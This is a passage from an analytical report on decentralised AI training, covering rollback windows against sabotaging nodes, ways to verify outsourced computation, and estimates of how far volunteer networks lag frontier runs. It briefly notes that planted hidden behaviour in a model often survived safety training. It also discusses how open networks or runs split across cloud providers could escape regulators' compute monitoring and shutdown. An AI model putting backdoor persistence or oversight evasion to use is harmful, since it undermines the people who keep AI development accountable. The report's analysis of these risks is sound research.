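| 2 hours | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 day | 3.3% | 14% |
| 5 days | 17% | 71% |
| 7 days | 23% | 100% |

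In the bottom right corner, the network trains for seven days, loses seven days and never advances.

λ is the rate of successful challenges, which can be lower than the rate of false updates because a rollback also removes any false updates that came after the disputed one. If false updates arrive at random, on average one for every T days of training, the share of progress lost is D/(T + D). With T and D both at seven days, the run loses half its progress instead of all of it.

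A saboteur can do more harm by sending a new false update straight after every rollback, which could limit the run to about one round of progress a week. The saboteur would lose one stake a week and need a new identity each time.

Larger networks can tolerate less delay. Suppose each node sends one false update a year. With 20 nodes and a seven-day delay, the run loses 28% of its progress. With 1,000 nodes it loses 95%, or 19% if the delay is cut to two hours. Faulty chips alone should cause far fewer rollbacks than this assumed rate would. The silent errors that Meta noticed while training Llama 3 405B amount to about one per eight-GPU server every 50 years, so most successful challenges would probably be against cheats.

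Rollbacks also need storage. Saving Covenant-72B's weights after every round for seven days would take about 69 terabytes. Each node would also have to restore its own optimiser averages and unsent changes, and a node that had since left the network might have taken the only copies of its own with it.

### Waiting, rolling back or carrying on

A network could avoid rollbacks by waiting until the window closes before using an update. At seven days per round, Covenant-72B's 5,000 rounds would take 96 years. Even a two-hour wait per round would extend training from about 73 days to 16 months. Nodes could keep training while they waited, but their updates would be out of date when they entered the model. Gauntlet, Covenant-72B's scoring system, already penalises nodes that are more than about three updates out of step.

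Waiting for results to be checked is much more practical in reinforcement learning. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect checked the outside nodes' answers before training on them, so rejected answers never affected the weights. The wait did little harm, because answers from a slightly older version of the model are still useful for training.

The Covenant-72B training run kept every update that its validator had selected. A node whose later work scored badly would earn less, but its earlier updates stayed in the weights.

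This approach relies on later training to repair the damage, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Many of the loss spikes in the bit-flipping tests soon faded, but the hidden behaviour that Ersoy's team planted often survived safety training. Continuing to train is therefore a much better response to crude faults than to careful sabotage.

Consilience also applies updates quickly, adding each one to the model two steps after a node produces it. Selected nodes, which Nous Research calls witnesses, report arrivals in a compact record, which occasionally lists a result that did not arrive. These reports do not show whether a result is correct. The network could roll back to a checkpoint saved at the end of each block of steps, but without practical verification, it has no reliable way to decide when a rollback is needed.

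INTELLECT-1 returned to a checkpoint once, because several nodes had dropped out together. Gensyn's Verde could support a challenge window for training, since it can settle a dispute over a single step. However, Gensyn's current documentation covers developer tools, including one that makes answers from finished models reproducible, and an archive of paused test-network products. The large runs so far therefore provide no practical experience of rolling back a model after a successful challenge.

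### Four approaches compared

How long a result stays open to rejection depends on how the network checks it. In *Game of Coding*, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) compare three existing approaches to outsourced computation with their own proposal.

| Approach | Low overhead | Tolerates approximate arithmetic | Fast finality | Withstands a dishonest majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proofs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
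| Optimistic checking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Redundant computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Game of coding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Optimistic checking accepts a result unless somebody challenges it in time, so one honest challenger is enough to get a wrong result rejected. In redundant computing, several nodes do the same task and the network takes, for example, the median answer, so honest nodes must outnumber dishonest ones. More efficient versions split a task into K coded parts instead of repeating it whole, but they need at least K more honest nodes than dishonest ones.

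Two of the marks look generous for large training runs. A proof allows fast finality only after it has been generated, and proving a single node's round of Covenant-72B would take one GPU an estimated two to three weeks, longer than the seven-day window that proofs are supposed to avoid. Redundant computing adds little work for each node, but if three nodes run every task, the network can do only a third as much new work.

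Optimistic checking can work with approximate arithmetic. TAO, a system that Yao and colleagues built, tolerates the rounding differences between honest machines with almost no extra overhead. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues ruled out optimistic checking in this setting because of those differences, so their conclusion is out of date.

However, TAO's solution weakens optimistic checking's mark in the last column, because the solution's tighter limits depend on a committee with an honest majority and its looser ones let some attacks through. Gensyn's fixed order of operations doesn't require an honest majority, but it made training OPEN-1B about five times slower. With that method, optimistic checking would instead lose its mark for low overhead.

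Neither solution removes the challenge window. TAO pays a node only after the window closes. That delay is reasonable for a single answer from a finished model, but slow finality remains the more serious objection for training.

### The game of coding

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues note that nodes usually earn a reward only when the network accepts their results. Someone who cheats to earn the reward or influence the answer therefore has a reason to submit plausible results.

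In their model, several nodes estimate the same number. Honest answers differ from the true value by at most Δ, because of rounding, for example. A collector, typically a smart contract, announces a threshold η and accepts the answers only if

highest answer − lowest answer ≤ η × Δ

It then uses the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. Honest answers are never more than 2Δ apart, so 2 is the strictest sensible threshold.

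Suppose Δ is 1, the true value is 10 and the only honest node answers 10.4. With a threshold of 2, an attacker can answer up to 12.4, which moves the midpoint to 11.4. With a threshold of 6.75, the attacker can answer up to 17.15, which moves the midpoint to about 13.8. But the attacker doesn't know the honest node's exact answer, so a bigger lie is more likely to make the collector reject everything.

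The collector must choose the threshold first, knowing that the attacker will respond to it. In one worked example, the collector's score is 25 times the chance of acceptance, minus the average squared error. The table shows the outcome when the attacker makes the best response to each threshold.

| Threshold | Chance of acceptance | Typical error | Collector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 1.4 | 7.2 |
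| 6.75 | 81% | 3.2 | 10.1 |

The looser threshold is best for this collector, but the typical error is more than three times the largest error an honest node would make. The result depends heavily on the factor of 25. In another example, where both sides care less about acceptance, the collector chooses a threshold of 2 and the attacker's response results in no accepted answers.

In this game, an attacker with a hundred false nodes can do no more harm than with one, because only the highest and lowest answers matter. If the attacker supplied both extremes, the honest answers would lie between them, and the midpoint would tend to be closer to the truth than if the attacker supplied only one. A single honest node per task can therefore be enough.

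All of this is theory about estimating one number, and nobody has shown that it works for an update with billions of entries. It also requires at least two nodes to do every task, which cuts the network's useful computing power by at least half. If Δ covers only rounding differences, an error of 3Δ might be harmless in a single answer but could build up over a training run.

The collector also needs to know what the attacker wants. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe a way to learn a good threshold by trying several and recording how often the answers pass. The method assumes that the attacker responds to each threshold and does not plan ahead to mislead the collector. They also found a case in which adding honest nodes left the collector worse off, because the attacker changed tactics.

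The approach doesn't work against someone who doesn't care whether the network accepts their answer. A rival who only wants the run to fail could send an absurd number for every task, and the collector would have to reject the honest answers too.

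## Estimates of how far decentralised networks are from frontier scale

A decentralised network would need enough chips for a frontier run even if it could check every result instantly and with no overhead. In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised training was growing fast and could probably work at frontier scale, but that its developers were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Since then, the gap between the largest decentralised and centralised training runs has roughly doubled.

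### The 2025 estimate

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Its frontier figure was an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which is about 800 times the top of that range and 8,000 times the bottom.

Epoch AI also compared computing speeds. It put Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Microsoft's Atlanta site could perform about 3 × 10²⁰, or 300 times as many, if its chips did 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of their rated speed.

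Epoch AI's figure for Templar looks too high. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over roughly 73 days, an average of 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The run had roughly 200 B200 chips, which would reach 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at their full rated 8-bit speed. Epoch AI may therefore have compared a theoretical maximum for the network with a realistic speed for the data centre. At Covenant-72B's actual average, the data centre is nearly 4,000 times faster than the network.

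### The catch-up sum

Decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, which Epoch AI converts to about 20 times a year. Frontier runs were growing 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year, so

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(4)

A 1,000-fold gap would take 5.0 years to close. Epoch AI's estimate of five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. The estimate depends just as much on the growth rate. A 600,000-fold increase is 20 times a year if it took four and a half years, but only 14 times a year if it took five. At the lower rate, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take more than six and a half years.

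The calculation also assumes that each FLOP contributes equally to model quality in both settings. If a network of 10,000 nodes needs six times as much computation to train an equally good model, which is Epoch AI's naive estimate, catching up would take about 15 months longer.

The least plausible assumption is that these growth rates continue for five and a half years. By then, a frontier run would use about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and decentralised runs would have grown another 14 million-fold. Epoch AI does not expect this to happen.

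### One year later

| | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest frontier run with an estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Largest decentralised run | up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, unfinished | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, completed |
| Gap between runs | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Leading data centre, at 30% of rated speed | 3 × 10²⁰ per second | 9 × 10²⁰ per second |
| Gap to Templar at Epoch AI's 2025 figure | about 300 | about 1,000 |

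OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now has the highest estimate of training computation in Epoch AI's database, according to Our World in Data. It used less than twice as much as Grok 4, which came out about 14 months earlier. If computation had grown fivefold a year, it would have used 6.5 times as much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives the fivefold rate, but as an average since 2020. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger training run may be missing.

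The data-centre figure is for Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated the site's rated speed in August at 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, and the site has since grown by about a third. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI share it, so a single training run would probably not use all of its capacity.

Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest completed decentralised run. At a growth rate of 20 times a year, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP should have followed by now. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a much larger model on the same network, but no results seem to have appeared. A trillion-parameter model that used all its weights for every token and trained on 20 tokens per weight would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 50 years at Covenant-72B's average speed.

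Networks of home computers have made more progress. Avraham and colleagues used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, 16 times as much as Pluralis's earlier volunteer run but 1/36,000 of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

With a gap of 2,000, the catch-up calculation again gives five and a half years, now counted from December 2026, so the projected date is a year later than the one estimated a year earlier.

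The gap is smaller if "frontier" refers to what a model can do. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the state of the art. Covenant-72B used only about 1/200 of that. But Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more. McCandlish also credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and an open network would need equally good ones to benefit.

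### Idle chips

Epoch AI considers three guides to how much computing power a network could gather. The highest is the world's stock of AI chips, which it put at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100). Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the stock at 20.2 million for March 2026.

About 180,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the stock, could match GPT-6 Astra's computation in 100 days if they ran at 30% of their rated 8-bit speed.

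It is unclear how many chips owners would contribute. Five large companies hold around 71% of the world's AI computing power. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers use less than half of the total, but other customers use much of the rest. Chips that are idle overnight may also be busy in the morning. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, 180,000 of them would cost nearly $6 billion, and their owners would want to be paid for their use.

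### Folding@home

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, is a better guide to how much computing power people will donate. Its peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if sustained for 100 days. That is similar to the compute used to train models of GPT-4's generation, but 45 times less than that used for GPT-6 Astra.

The peak was brief. Long dates it to March 2020, puts it at only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ and says that normal capacity was much lower. Kryś and colleagues count 280,000 GPUs at the peak, but warn that the operation count for protein simulation can't be applied directly to AI training because the two workloads are too different.

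Data from an actual training run, Pluralis-8B, give another estimate. If 280,000 participants each contributed as much per day as its 330 participants did on average, they would reach about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. This is higher than the Folding@home figure because the graphics cards are newer, but it assumes that a network almost 850 times larger would run just as efficiently.

Memory is another limit. Long notes that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes. Training needs four to ten times that, or 8 to 20 gigabytes, which just fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. In a model with a trillion weights in 100 equal layers, each layer would need 80 to 200 gigabytes for training.

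Long suggests that a home computer could process such a layer in pieces, keeping the rest in ordinary memory, or that several computers could share it. Working in pieces is slow, and sharing a layer means tensor parallelism, which is unworkable over the internet. Long also points to Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, and calls its lower memory speed a marginal drawback, though by Long's figures an H100's memory is eight times faster.

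### Bitcoin

Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them. Epoch AI estimates that Bitcoin miners' equipment cost about $30 billion, based on the network's 943 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ hashes) and one mining company's estimate of $30 million per exahash per second. The same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At Colossus 2's prices, it would pay for about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

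The mining equipment could not do this work because its chips calculate hashes and perform no floating-point operations. The comparison is therefore only about money and electricity.

Those two measures give very different estimates. Long prefers electricity and puts Bitcoin's average use in 2022 at 17 gigawatts, about 70 times the power of all the H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. AI companies have since caught up considerably. Colossus 2 now draws about 1.2 gigawatts, and the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. AI equipment also costs roughly 20 times as much per watt as mining equipment, so a network that attracted as much money as Bitcoin would get only about one gigawatt of AI chips.

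Mining is also easier to decentralise than training, because miners work independently and anyone can check a winning hash almost instantly, so the network can pay the right miner. Investors have been far more cautious about decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the main start-ups had raised a total of about $145 million, whereas Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026.

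### How long growth could last

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, which it says would allow 3 to 6 more years of growth at the current rate. The number of years looks wrong, because at the current rate of 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to six years fits growth of 4 times a year, which is the rate at which the gap with frontier scale is closing.

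If these ceilings are right, decentralised training runs would stop growing well before the catch-up date. Even the higher ceiling, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is about three times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Frontier runs would pass that level in about nine months if they returned to growing fivefold a year.

### Which limit comes first

Epoch AI believes that engineers can overcome slow links, uneven hardware and lack of trust, and that the main remaining obstacle is gathering enough chips. Long argues that there is "no core technical blocker" and that payment will attract more computing power than any company can assemble. Although they agree about bandwidth, they disagree about how many chips people will contribute.

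Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training, and that the problem gets harder as models grow.

Local steps have weakened this argument's point about delay, since Covenant-72B spent only about 6% of its time communicating. Its point about growing models is harder to answer. If data and model size grew together, a run with as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's would train a model about 44 times larger than Covenant-72B. By Epoch AI's own scaling rule, the ratio of communication time to computation time would then be over 600 times higher. With the same links and methods, the chips would be computing less than 3% of the time.

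The possible savings Epoch AI lists would not close this gap. Even with the full 64-fold gain it expected from compression and a further 4-fold gain from overlapping communication with training, INTELLECT-1's links could support only 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 60 times less than GPT-6 Astra used, and Epoch AI acknowledges that not all of these methods will work at scale. Much faster connections could make up the difference, but they would favour professional data centres over homes.

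The claim that trust is a solvable problem has even less support. Epoch AI's supporting note discusses only uneven and unreliable hardware. Long includes checking the computation among the problems "that must be solved" but leaves it to a later article.

These limits also multiply one another, because each inefficiency increases the number of chips a network must gather. The table starts with the number of chips needed to complete GPT-6 Astra's training computation in 100 days, then adds one inefficiency at a time.

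| Requirement | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single efficient cluster | 180,000 | 0.9% |
| Sixfold loss from using 10,000 nodes | 1.1 million | 5% |
| Two nodes do every task, as a check | 2.2 million | 11% |
| Exactly repeatable arithmetic, at OPEN-1B's 5.2-fold slowdown | 11 million | 57% |

Random checks would avoid most of the doubling, and better software could reduce the last factor. Even so, a network with enough chips for an efficient run might still need many times more. As Epoch AI argues, gathering chips looks like the first limit for a volunteer network, but the severity of that limit depends largely on inefficiency and checking.

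Kryś and colleagues doubt that better methods alone will help open networks catch up, since large companies can adopt any method that works. These companies can also afford the most advanced chips, whose fast memory can account for nearly half their cost.

### Rules that depend on visible data centres

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can see who is able to train a powerful model. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that this should remain easy even when companies spread a run over several sites, because only about a dozen companies own enough chips. An open network would have no such owner to monitor, and Kryś and colleagues warn that there might also be nobody who could shut it down. Such a network could matter before it reached the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has proposed that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead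 of 10²⁶, and a network with Folding@home's peak capacity could pass the lower threshold in about 50 days without a large data centre. Covenant-72B was trained with about one-twentieth of that compute. The same training methods could also help someone with enough money split a run among several cloud providers so that none saw its full size.
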